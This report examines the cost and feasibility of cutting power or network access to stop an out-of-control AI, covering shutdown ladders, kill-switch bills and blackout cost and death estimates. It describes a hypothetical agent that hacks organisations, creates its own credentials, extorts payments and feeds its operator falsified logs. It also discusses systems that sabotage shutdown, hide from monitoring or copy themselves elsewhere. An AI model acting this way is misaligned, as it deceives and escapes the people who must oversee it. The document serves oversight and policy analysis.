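# What it would cost to cut power or connectivity to stop an AI system, and whether anyone would do it

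## Ways to switch off an AI system from outside

A physical off-switch stops a computer system by removing what it runs on (electricity, network links or the building's operation) instead of instructing its software. People are interested in physical off-switches for artificial intelligence (AI) because they worry about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. An instruction to stop is no use if the system does not follow it or if nobody can give it.

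A cut of this kind rarely stops only its target, because hospitals, card payments, water pumps and food warehouses depend on the same grid and often on the same computing companies. The harm to people and services other than the target is the cut's collateral cost. This raises two questions: how much other people would lose, in money and in lives, and whether those in charge would order a cut, probably when nobody could be certain that the threat was real. Most of the evidence on both comes from blackouts, deliberate power cuts, government internet shutdowns and failures at cloud companies that had nothing to do with AI.

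### Where a large model runs

A large AI model is physically a very big file of numbers, called weights, loaded into the memory of specialised chips that sit in racks in a data centre. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, British legislators define a data centre as both the structure that houses, connects and operates the equipment and the electricity supply, cooling and security systems that keep it running. A user's request arrives over the internet, the chips compute an answer, and the answer travels back. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run code, log in to services or make payments over many steps without a person approving each one.

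Training a model, the long computation that produces its weights, requires an enormous concentration of chips. Serving the finished model to users requires far fewer chips, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University. Many more sites could therefore run a dangerous system than could have trained it, and they tend to be smaller and harder to spot. Many belong to neither the developer nor the user. Cloud companies rent out computing by the hour, and colocation data centres rent space and power to many firms. Weights can also be copied like any other file, so the same model can run in several buildings at once.

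### The ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder with six rungs. For each rung, they identify who would act and where the response would likely fail, but not how it would affect bystanders. The last column below is a rough inference of those effects, based on what each measure disconnects.

| Rung | Who acts | How it may fail | Who else it hurts |
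|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | Almost nobody |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that no human knows about | People who share the accounts or connections |
| 3. Model-level shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control | Every customer of that model |
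| 4. Facility-level shutdown | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised; a court order takes time | Every other tenant of the building, and their customers |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers (which carry traffic between networks), internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited | Everyone whose traffic uses the same links |
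| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States | The other tenants, and the neighbours too if the utility cannot isolate the site |

Colgan and colleagues put grid disconnection last because they judge it the least precise and the costliest measure, but that ordering holds only roughly. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji distinguish narrow interventions from broad ones and find both at every technical level. A network operator can block a single address or sever the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions may do more collateral damage. Shutting down a popular model, which is in the middle of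 the ordering, could therefore leave more people without service than cutting the power to one leased room.

Officials need certain information to choose the narrow version. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions that somebody has to answer before giving an order: where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. They call whoever has technical control of a switch the "intervention owner", who may well be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

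Physical measures matter only when the softer ones have failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act; it may be unable to act; the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it; or the people responsible may not agree in time that control is gone. These failures are not independent and could occur together, since a capable system could bring them about by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it.

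Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence gives the original developer no operational control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, creates new credentials for itself, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees, while feeding the firm falsified logs. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately severe case because officials might ignore the legal and organisational obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

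It is also close to the best case for an off-switch, because the hardware is at a known address and the bystanders are mostly the other tenants of one building. If the authorities knew only the city or the cloud provider, they would have to cut far more to be sure of reaching the system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats finding the chips as a precondition for inspecting them or shutting them down. It rates the tracking of chip shipments through manufacturers as technically ready today, but chips that verify their own location as still lacking a working prototype. As Colgan and colleagues concede, a power cut would probably fail altogether against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

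Two other obstacles remain even when the address is known. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut the power quickly and lawfully. On-site backup power can also keep a data centre running after a cut, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection.

### What lawmakers have proposed

Politicians usually speak of a "kill switch". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework* that the phrase "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to". Most of the American proposals concern shutdown at the model level. They would require a developer to be able to stop its own system, and some would let an official order it to do so.

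The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

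According to Anadolu Agency, the triggers include unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary could also act as a precaution, before any harm occurs, if a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, conceals its actions from monitoring, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. Officials could first tell the company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability, then order full suspension if that failed. The company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would get no access to its servers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but the restrictions would stay in force during the 48-hour appeal. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, and breaching the general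 duties up to $2 million a day.

The bill would cover few companies. It applies only if the computing used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at market prices and the operator earns at least $500 million a year from the system. The mid-sized firm in the Brown illustration would probably fall below those thresholds, while the developer that the bill did cover would have no control over the agent. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends in early January; otherwise the sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)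 reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Moran now co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

The AI Emergency Button Act, from the Republican senator John Kennedy, would require an off switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. Kennedy tried to pass it on 16 September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, did so, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later.

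California has gone further in its proposals. Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave state agencies and outside experts until 16 November to judge whether the law should require a kill switch, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Their report, which Newsom released on 18 November, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of loss of control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A shutdown order would be binding immediately,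 with court review afterwards.

None of this is law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says legislators return on 7 December and can then propose bills. It also quotes governor-elect Xavier Becerra promising to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". The report's proposals would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The federal bill allows 15 days, which is oddly long alongside an emergency power.

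The British proposals come closest to a physical off-switch. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with the support of 11 MPs, put forward an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres as well as AI systems. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, hold regular emergency exercises, and take mitigation measures before reopening. The government would give them as much notice as possible, which is fair to them, but an AI agent that had got into their systems could read the notice too. Operators could challenge the decision in the High Court.

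The government did not endorse Sobel's amendment, and it resisted a later one from Lord Clement-Jones in the House of Lords, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". On 19 October it tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Writing on 24 October in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interpreted a new government clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

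### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a government switch over any communications technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Reason recalls a precedent, the "internet kill switch" that American politicians proposed in 2010 and then abandoned, partly over fears for free speech. Thierer also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, and American developers to lose ground to Chinese ones that the law does not bind. Lieu answers that systems which now take actions, instead of only answering questions, call for a clear federal authority and process. The bill partly addresses the worry about abuse through the proportionality rule, the courts and the lack of any government access to servers, but it does less to address the worry about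 Chinese competition.

In the Senate, Paul objected that an open-ended mandate might require doctors to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy replied that the companies, not the government, would control the switch, and he rejected Paul's offer of a study committee, saying it would cause delay. His reply does not really answer the objection about prescription software. The revenue and cost thresholds in Lieu's bill address it better.

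Gary Barlet of Illumio, a firm that sells security to businesses, warned in IT Pro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that work built around a model could be "disrupted overnight" if the model became unavailable. Under Lieu's bill, officials could require developers to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That would help when one model is at fault, but much less when the data centre has lost power. Few customers seem ready even for the loss of a single model. A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals that IT Pro cites found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

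Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that the proposals leave dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what is switched off and when that is justified. Colgan and colleagues think that lawmakers have attended to the decision to shut a system down and neglected how to carry it out. Both complaints are fair. A third is that officials cannot judge whether a shutdown is "proportionate" or the "least restrictive" option without some estimate of what it would do to everybody else. For electricity, economists have a standard estimate called the value of lost load.

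## What a megawatt-hour of lost electricity is worth

The value of lost load is the cost of a power cut divided by the amount of electricity that customers would have used during the cut but did not get. Economists usually express it in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), and one megawatt-hour is about three weeks' electricity for a Texan household. Grid planners use it to decide how much to spend on reliability. Another power line is worth building if it prevents outages that would cost customers more than the line does. Officials could make a first estimate of the damage from a deliberate cut by multiplying the value of lost load by the megawatt-hours customers would lose.

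The value of lost load is the cost of an outage divided by the electricity customers would have used during it. Brattle, a consultancy, surveyed customers on the Texas grid for its *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024). The average household would pay $7.03 to avoid a one-hour outage without warning. It would have used about 1.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in that hour, so its value of lost load is $3,964 per MWh. A small business would have used only slightly more, 1.9 kWh, but expects to lose $1,268, which works out at $666,907 per MWh. The loss itself is modest, and the value per MWh is so high mainly because the business uses so little electricity.

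### Four ways to estimate it

Most official figures come from surveys. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load for Alberta* lists Great Britain, Australia and Texas among the places that use surveys. Researchers can ask customers what they would pay to avoid an outage (willingness to pay), what payment they would accept to put up with one (willingness to accept), or what an outage would cost them directly.

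*ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) describes how Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory updated the online tool that American utilities use to estimate the cost of outages. Households said whether they would pay for an imaginary backup service that would spare them one particular outage. Some heard a low price first, say $5, and those who agreed then heard a higher one, say $10. Others started at $10 and heard the lower price only if they refused. A statistical model then estimated average willingness to pay from these answers. Businesses instead estimated their direct costs: lost sales, damaged materials and restarting, minus any savings such as unused fuel.

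Households put a higher value on lost electricity when asked what compensation they would accept for an outage than when asked what they would pay to avoid one. One reason is that their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. People also tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and most regard a working supply as something they already have a right to. London Economics, a consultancy, found this gap in a 2013 study for the British government and the energy regulator. It based its headline figure of about £17,000 per MWh, for a winter weekday peak, on willingness to accept. British planners relied on that figure for years, but it is now out of date.

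Survey wording also affects the estimates. Larsen and colleagues offered fixed prices because people who have to name their own price tend to understate it. Brattle warns that drawing attention to outages may instead lead people to overvalue reliability. A question about direct costs leaves out inconvenience, which is probably a large part of what a household suffers in a short outage.

A cruder method, which needs no survey, is to divide a country's output by its electricity use. In 2025 the United States produced about $30 trillion of goods and services and used a little over 4 billion MWh, so each megawatt-hour supported roughly $7,500 of output. The average retail price of a megawatt-hour was about $140, less than a fiftieth of that. The gap is plausible, because a restaurant that loses power at seven in the evening loses the whole night's takings and saves only a few dollars on its bill.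 But the calculation assumes that all output stops with the power and that none of it is made up later, and it leaves out spoiled stock and the cost of restarting. Brattle thinks the method may understate business losses in the short run and overstate them in the long run, as firms learn to use electricity more efficiently.

Spending on backup power shows what customers do, which may differ from what they tell researchers. If a firm pays $10,000 a year for a generator that it expects to supply half a megawatt-hour a year during outages, it must value that electricity at $20,000 per MWh or more. It is harder to infer a value for customers who don't buy backup. Brattle notes that households in poorer areas are less likely to buy batteries, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that people who can't afford backup don't mind outages.

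Finally, researchers can add up the losses from past blackouts. This method counts actual losses, including those that no survey respondent would have thought of. But severe blackouts are rare, and they differ in weather, length and grid, so an average over them means little.

### Current estimates

The Texas and Berkeley Lab figures below are based on households' willingness to pay to avoid outages and on businesses' direct costs. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Values of customer reliability* (2024) uses willingness to pay for most businesses too, and direct costs only for very large ones.

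| Place and prices | Customers | Length of outage | Value per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2024 US$ | Households | 1 hour / 16 hours | $3,964 / $1,091 |
| | Small businesses | 1 hour / 16 hours | $666,907 / $239,280 |
| | Medium and large businesses | 1 hour / 16 hours | $22,721 / $9,463 |
| | All customers | 1 hour / 16 hours | $35,685 / $13,581 |
| United States, 2025 US$ | Households | 2 hours / 24 hours | $5,030 / $2,180 |
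| | Businesses and other organisations | 2 hours / 24 hours | $100,000 / $31,000 |
| Australia, 2024 A$ | Households | Up to 12 hours | A$41,480 |
| | Commercial | Up to 12 hours | A$34,390 |
| | Industrial | Up to 12 hours | A$33,490 |
| | Very large industrial | Up to 12 hours | A$12,220 |
| | Very large metals producers | Up to 12 hours | A$5,380 |

In December 2025 the Australian Energy Regulator (2025) raised all its values by 3.81% for inflation, bringing the household figure to about A$43,100. The European Union has no single figure, because under EU law each country that sets a reliability standard makes its own estimate.

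The value per megawatt-hour is generally lower for longer outages, because the total loss grows more slowly than the amount of electricity not supplied. A Texas household that would pay $7 to avoid one hour without power would pay only $31 to avoid sixteen. Applying a one-hour figure to a day-long cut will therefore overstate the cost.

These values are also less certain than their precision suggests. Small businesses use about 3% of the electricity in Texas, but they value it so highly that they account for more than half of the one-hour average for all customers. Only 1.2% of the businesses that Brattle contacted completed the survey, and just 36 of those were large, so Brattle borrowed 26 more responses from another survey. Its 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about $25,000 to $53,000. In Australia, the value for very large industrial customers fell from A$117,990 in 2019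 to A$12,220 in 2024, partly because different firms answered. Households have a higher value than every class of business in Australia, but a far lower one in Texas. An estimate that depends on these values could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### One campus or a whole region

Suppose officials cut the power for 24 hours to an AI campus that draws 1 gigawatt. The energy not served is 24,000 MWh. If they cannot isolate the campus, or do not know which site to cut, they might have to black out a region that draws 30 gigawatts, which would raise the total to 720,000 MWh. Of the three values below, the Texas value for 16 hours is the best to use, because it is the closest to a full day that Brattle estimated with reasonable precision.

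| Value per MWh | Campus | Region |
|---|---|---|
| $13,581 (Texas, 16 hours) | $326 million | $9.8 billion |
| $35,685 (Texas, 1 hour) | $856 million | $25.7 billion |
| $7,500 (US output per MWh) | $180 million | $5.4 billion |

The regional totals are plausible. Berkeley Lab estimates that a 24-hour outage for every customer in Texas, which uses well over 30 gigawatts, could cost tens of billions of dollars.

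Cutting power to the region costs 30 times as much in every row because the region uses 30 times as much electricity as the campus. If the AI system runs only on that campus, either cut stops the machines it runs on, and the additional $9.5 billion is the cost of being unable to cut off the campus alone. Even if the chance of needing such a cut were one in a thousand, it would be worth spending up to roughly $9.5 million beforehand on the switches, site records and rehearsals that would let a utility isolate the campus.

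The regional bill could be higher. Texas utilities rarely disconnect large sites that take power directly from the high-voltage transmission network, even when they shed load (deliberately cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running). When Brattle left those sites out, the 16-hour average rose to $26,033 per MWh, which would raise the regional bill to $18.7 billion. A gigawatt campus would almost certainly connect directly to the transmission network, so an order for ordinary load shedding could cut power to homes and shops without shutting down the AI system.

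The campus figure of $326 million is much less reliable than the regional one, because a data centre is very different from the average customer. Large users generally lose less per megawatt-hour. In Larsen and colleagues' model, a customer that uses 3,376 kWh a year loses $1,460 in a 24-hour outage, and one that uses 402,480 kWh loses $41,525. The larger customer uses 119 times as much electricity but loses only 28 times as much money. A gigawatt campus at full power would use more than 20,000 times as much electricity as that larger customer, which is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the relationship.

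An estimate based on revenue supports the same conclusion. If the campus earned $10 billion a year by renting out computing, it would lose $27 million in income from a day without power, or about $1,100 per MWh, which is less than a tenth of the Texas average. Strictly speaking, any part of this loss that falls on the AI system's own operator is not a collateral cost.

A value based on what the electricity customer loses does not include the losses of the campus's own customers, which could be much larger. Few outsiders may notice a lost day if the campus only trains models, but if it also hosts hospital records or card payments, the harm to their users could far exceed the lost rent. Brattle found that infrastructure businesses, a group that includes both data centres and refineries, lose an average of $50,180 per outage, over five times as much as manufacturers. An average across such different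 businesses cannot be used to estimate the cost of cutting power to one particular building, and officials would learn more from a list of the building's tenants.

### Where the measure breaks down

Larsen and colleagues designed their cost questions for outages of up to 24 hours, and did not consider how many other people would lose power at the same time. Both limits matter for an off-switch, since an AI emergency could last longer than a day. When they asked separately about longer outages, most households answered that they would temporarily move elsewhere, which works only if somewhere within reach still has electricity. Most businesses would shut until the power returned.

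Brattle did ask about outages longer than a day. Texan households would pay about $31 to avoid one day without power and $44 to avoid three, so the second and third days together seem to matter to them less than half as much as the first. That is hard to believe, because by then food has spoiled and the water may have stopped. Brattle advises against using these values to plan for long outages, partly because few respondents have lived through one.

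The effect of cutting everybody off at once is harder to work out, because gains elsewhere offset some losses while other losses spread. When one shop loses power, a rival down the street may gain its customers, so the town loses less than the shop does. If the whole town is dark, those sales disappear or go elsewhere, and businesses outside the area that still have power may lose suppliers and customers. Simply multiplying the electricity lost by a value per megawatt-hour is therefore unreliable, especially at national scale. Larsen and colleagues want to use survey answers in models of the regional economy to estimate these wider effects. T&D World's *Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory Help Utilities Understand Power Outage Costs* describes the laboratory's separate tool for outages of more than 24 hours, and the Australian regulator has a separate value for those of more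 than 12 hours.

In Brattle's survey, advance notice reduced a small business's expected loss in a one-hour outage from $1,268 to $703, and a medium or large business's from $7,413 to $5,347. But the notice has to be long enough to act on. Only 11% of households thought one hour would be enough to reduce the cost and inconvenience significantly, while 38% wanted at least a day and 20% thought no amount would help. Officials who had just discovered a dangerous system could rarely wait a day, so it makes sense to start from the values for outages without warning.

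The measure works worst for critical services. Brattle found that hospitals, police and fire stations, waterworks and similar customers expect to lose an average of $3,680 per outage, about twice as much as customers with no critical role. That ratio understates how much worse it is to lose a hospital than an ordinary business, because Brattle asked these organisations about their own costs, which don't include the harm to a patient whose operation is delayed.

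### Adding deaths to the bill

Household surveys of what people would pay to keep the power on do not measure what a life is worth, because a family can offer only what it can afford. Brattle found that households with a medical need for electricity would pay more than others to avoid short outages but about the same to avoid longer ones, although the danger presumably grows with the length of the outage.

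Analysts therefore add deaths separately, using the value of a statistical life. They estimate this from what people pay to reduce small risks, or from the extra wages workers require for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses this $13.7 million figure for 2024.

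If the day-long regional blackout caused 100 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected for that place and season), they would add $1.37 billion to its $9.8 billion cost, or about 14%. It would take more than 700 deaths to double the cost of the blackout, but only 24 to double the $326 million cost of cutting off the campus. Those deaths could happen far away if hospitals elsewhere depended on the campus's computers, so somebody would have to check who relies on the campus before assuming that a narrow cut would be cheap.

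The objection to this sum is that it treats a death as interchangeable with spoiled food and lost sales. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, not what would compensate someone for being killed, and the dead cannot receive compensation anyway. The risks of a blackout also fall mostly on people who depend on oxygen machines or refrigerated medicine, and who never agreed to bear them. And because willingness to pay rises with income, the same method produces lower values in poorer countries, which would make a deadly blackout there look cheaper.

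Defenders of putting a dollar value on life reply that officials who refuse to do so still trade lives against money in these decisions, without stating the rate. This is a good answer when the choice is between losing money and losing lives. But in an AI emergency, both the cut and leaving the system running could kill people, and officials can compare those deaths directly without converting them into dollars. It is better to estimate lives and money separately, and to combine them only if the decision depends on the combined figure.

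## The 2003 Northeast blackout: deaths and medical care without grid power

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a power failure that had begun in northern Ohio spread across parts of eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. It cut off an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout was accidental, but it is one of the few of its size for which researchers have estimated both the money lost and the excess deaths.

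The blackout developed over about two hours, then spread within minutes. The computers of FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio, began to fail at 14:14, and three of its high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:57. Another line tripped at about 16:06, and by 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into separate electrical islands. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004), investigators attributed the blackout to operator error, line maintenance problems and a lack of reactive power, which holds up the voltage. FirstEnergy's operators also failed to shed load while doing so could still have contained the blackout.

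### What the blackout cost

ICF Consulting estimated the cost of the blackout by multiplying the electricity not served by a value per megawatt-hour. It based that value on a study of the 1977 New York City blackout, which put direct costs, such as spoiled goods and lost wages, at $0.66 per kWh and indirect costs at $3.45 per kWh. Together these came to about 120 times the retail price of electricity in 1977. For 2003, ICF assumed a multiple between 80 and 120 and applied it to a retail price of $93 per MWh. It guessed from early announcements that all 61,800 megawatts were off for four hours, half of that for the next ten, and progressively less over three days, for a total of 918,800 MWh.

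Anderson Economic Group added up separate kinds of loss from the blackout. *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), from ELCON, a trade group for large industrial users of electricity, lists them. Workers and investors lost $4.2 billion in income, utilities had $1 billion to $2 billion in costs, and spoiled or lost goods were worth $380 million to $940 million. Governments spent another $15 million to $100 million on overtime and emergency services.

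| Estimate | What it counts | Total, 2003 US$ | Per MWh not served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force | A range of estimates of total US costs | $4–10 billion | $4,400–10,900 |
| ICF Consulting | Electricity not served, at 80 to 120 times its retail price | $6.8–10.3 billion | $7,440–11,160 |
| Anderson Economic Group | Lost income, utility and government costs, spoiled goods | $4.5–8.2 billion | $4,900–8,900 |
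| US Department of Energy | A single total, the one the press cited most | About $6 billion | $6,500 |

The last column divides every total by ICF's 918,800 MWh, which includes Ontario's share. The Task Force range and Anderson Economic Group's total cover only American losses, so dividing them by American megawatt-hours alone would give a higher cost per megawatt-hour.

Anderson Economic Group's estimate is a better check on the value of lost load than ICF's, which assumes a cost per megawatt-hour carried over from 1977. More than four-fifths of that 1977 figure is knock-on costs, which are the hardest to measure. Consumer prices rose by about 70% between 2003 and 2024, so Anderson's range is roughly $8,300 to $15,200 per MWh in 2024 money. On ICF's timeline, the average megawatt was off for about 15 hours, and Brattle's Texas survey figure for a 16-hour outage, $13,581, falls within Anderson's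 range. The match is loose, but Anderson's and Brattle's methods have almost nothing in common, so it gives some reason to trust survey values for outages of about this length.

Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Economy.com, said at the time that blackouts, like snowstorms, are a nuisance but don't measurably affect annual statistics (OODA Loop, 2003). He was probably right about the United States, where the $6 billion loss was about 0.06% of a $10 trillion economy. Canada's loss was easier to see because Ontario accounts for nearly half of the country's economy. The Task Force found that Canadian output was down 0.7% in August and that the country lost a net 18.9 million working hours. The drop in August output was also only about 0.06% of a full year's output.

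The losses were uneven and continued after the power returned. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association surveyed its members and estimated direct costs of $1.08 billion across 12,300 firms, or nearly $88,000 each, according to ELCON. Their plants stopped for 36 hours on average, more than twice as long as the average megawatt of demand went without power. Parts of Ohio may have waited longer than most for power, and factories also need time to restart.

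A blackout could cost even more if its cause frightened people. ICF Consulting had earlier simulated a terrorist attack on California's grid and put the damage at about $18 billion. In the simulation, tourism suffered most because people avoided travelling even after the power came back. People might react similarly if officials blacked out a region because an AI system was out of control, although a planned cut should spare the equipment that terrorists would destroy.

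### Deaths in New York City

Neither ICF nor Anderson Economic Group put a price on deaths. New York City's health department attributed six deaths to the blackout, most from carbon monoxide poisoning. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated about 90 deaths.

They used the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to work out how many people would normally have died on 14 and 15 August 2003. Their model is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events. In simplified form:

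log(expected deaths on day *t*) = baseline + day of the week + weather + season + long-term trend + β × *B*(*t*)

*B*(*t*) is 1 on the two days of the blackout and 0 on all other days. The other terms estimate how many deaths would have occurred on those two days with the power on, and β measures how far the actual deaths departed from that estimate. The proportional increase in deaths is e^β − 1. A plain Poisson model assumes that the variance of daily deaths equals their average. Anderson and Bell allowed for more variation than that, so that they would not mistake ordinary fluctuations for an effect of the blackout.

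Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%). Total deaths rose by 28%, which implies that about 320 people would have died over the two days without the blackout. Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* attributes 38 of the 90 additional deaths to cardiovascular conditions, 12 to accidents, three to respiratory problems and 37 to other conditions. People aged 65 to 74 had the largest increase, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a later study that compares the two blackouts.

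The death tolls of six and 90 differ mostly because of how the deaths were counted. A doctor can connect a carbon monoxide death to a generator running indoors. But a man who has a fatal heart attack after climbing 15 flights of stairs looks much like any other heart patient, and his death certificate probably won't mention that the lift was out.

Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August after the blackout. This is good evidence that the blackout didn't only kill people who would have died within days anyway. If it had, deaths should have fallen below normal in the following days. But something else might have made that August a little deadlier than the model predicted, in which case the blackout caused somewhat fewer than 90 deaths.

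The study also covers only one event in one city, so its estimate would include the effects of anything else unusual about those two days. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval of about 36 to 125 for deaths from disease alone. The model also treats 14 and 15 August as whole days, which includes 16 hours before the power failed. If all 90 deaths occurred in the 29 hours when at least part of the city had no electricity, the increase during those hours was closer to 45%.

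Anderson and Bell could not determine what killed each person. Anderson told the news service Reuters Health that most food shops and pharmacies were closed, which is dangerous for diabetics and anyone short of medicine. Ambulances were slower, according to Fox News, and mobile phones did not work for part of the blackout. Firefighters had to rescue hundreds of people from lifts, and many flats in tall buildings had no running water. Shao Lin, an epidemiologist at the state health department, suggested stress and fumes from idling buses as further causes.

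The evidence that air pollution caused the deaths is weak. The city's monitors were off during the blackout, although some pollutants rose shortly afterwards. Across the wider region, the air became much cleaner because coal-fired power stations had stopped. Discover's *The Pollution Blackout* reports that sulphur dioxide fell by 90% and ozone by half within 24 hours. Exhaust fumes could still have been worse at street level, but only three of the 90 deaths were due to respiratory problems, so pollution probably wasn't the main cause.

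### Ambulances and hospitals

*Impact of Citywide Blackout on an Urban Emergency Medical Services System* (Freese, Richmand and colleagues, 2012) compares the 29 hours of the blackout with the same hours in the five preceding weeks. The city's emergency medical service handled 7,844 incidents, about twice the usual 3,860. Calls for cardiac arrest rose from 76 to 119, while calls about drugs, alcohol and psychological emergencies fell by nearly half.

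The median ambulance response time was only a minute longer than usual. The longer delay was at the dispatch centre, where the median time to process a call rose from 1.1 minutes to 5.5, a difference that matters a great deal in cardiac arrest. Firefighters trained in first aid reached some cardiac arrest patients sooner than ambulances could have.

When the grid fails, hospital ventilators and other devices switch to their internal batteries. Diesel generators should start within seconds, and switches then connect selected circuits to them. Those circuits normally include life support, operating theatres, emergency lighting and alarms. Air conditioning, kitchens, most lifts and some imaging machines may stay off, depending on how much generating capacity the hospital bought.

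Even a hospital with working generators loses many services in a blackout. *Blackout 2003*, a review of four hospitals in a large inner-city area, lists problems with lifts, water, communications, computers, ventilation, X-rays, isolation rooms and sanitation, as well as too little emergency power. In Relias Media's *Blackout creates influx of patients, generator woes*, a nurse manager describes an emergency department where nobody could use the toilets. The department briefly had to turn patients away while staff refilled the X-ray processor's water supply. People who were not ill also came in to cool off or find a bathroom.

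Emergency generators failed at several New York hospitals during the blackout, according to *Blackout of 2003* (Beatty, Phelps and colleagues, 2006). When a generator fails, anaesthesia machines and ventilators run on their batteries for only 30 to 90 minutes, according to *How Do I Prepare for OR Power Failure?* from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. The surgeon meanwhile loses suction, video displays and the electrical instruments that cut tissue and seal blood vessels. No central system records power failures in American hospitals, so nobody knows how often they happen.

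A generator can fail even when its engine is intact, as happened during Hurricane Sandy in October 2012. Bellevue Hospital in Manhattan had generators on its 13th floor, but the pumps that supplied their fuel were in the basement, which flooded. Staff and National Guard soldiers carried fuel up the stairs until the hospital could evacuate its patients, who numbered about 700. A few streets away, NYU Langone lost its backup power on the first night, and its staff carried some 300 patients down dark stairwells. A deliberate power cut would not flood basements, so Sandy is a worse case than an off-switch would normally create, although the failures of 2003 happened in dry weather.

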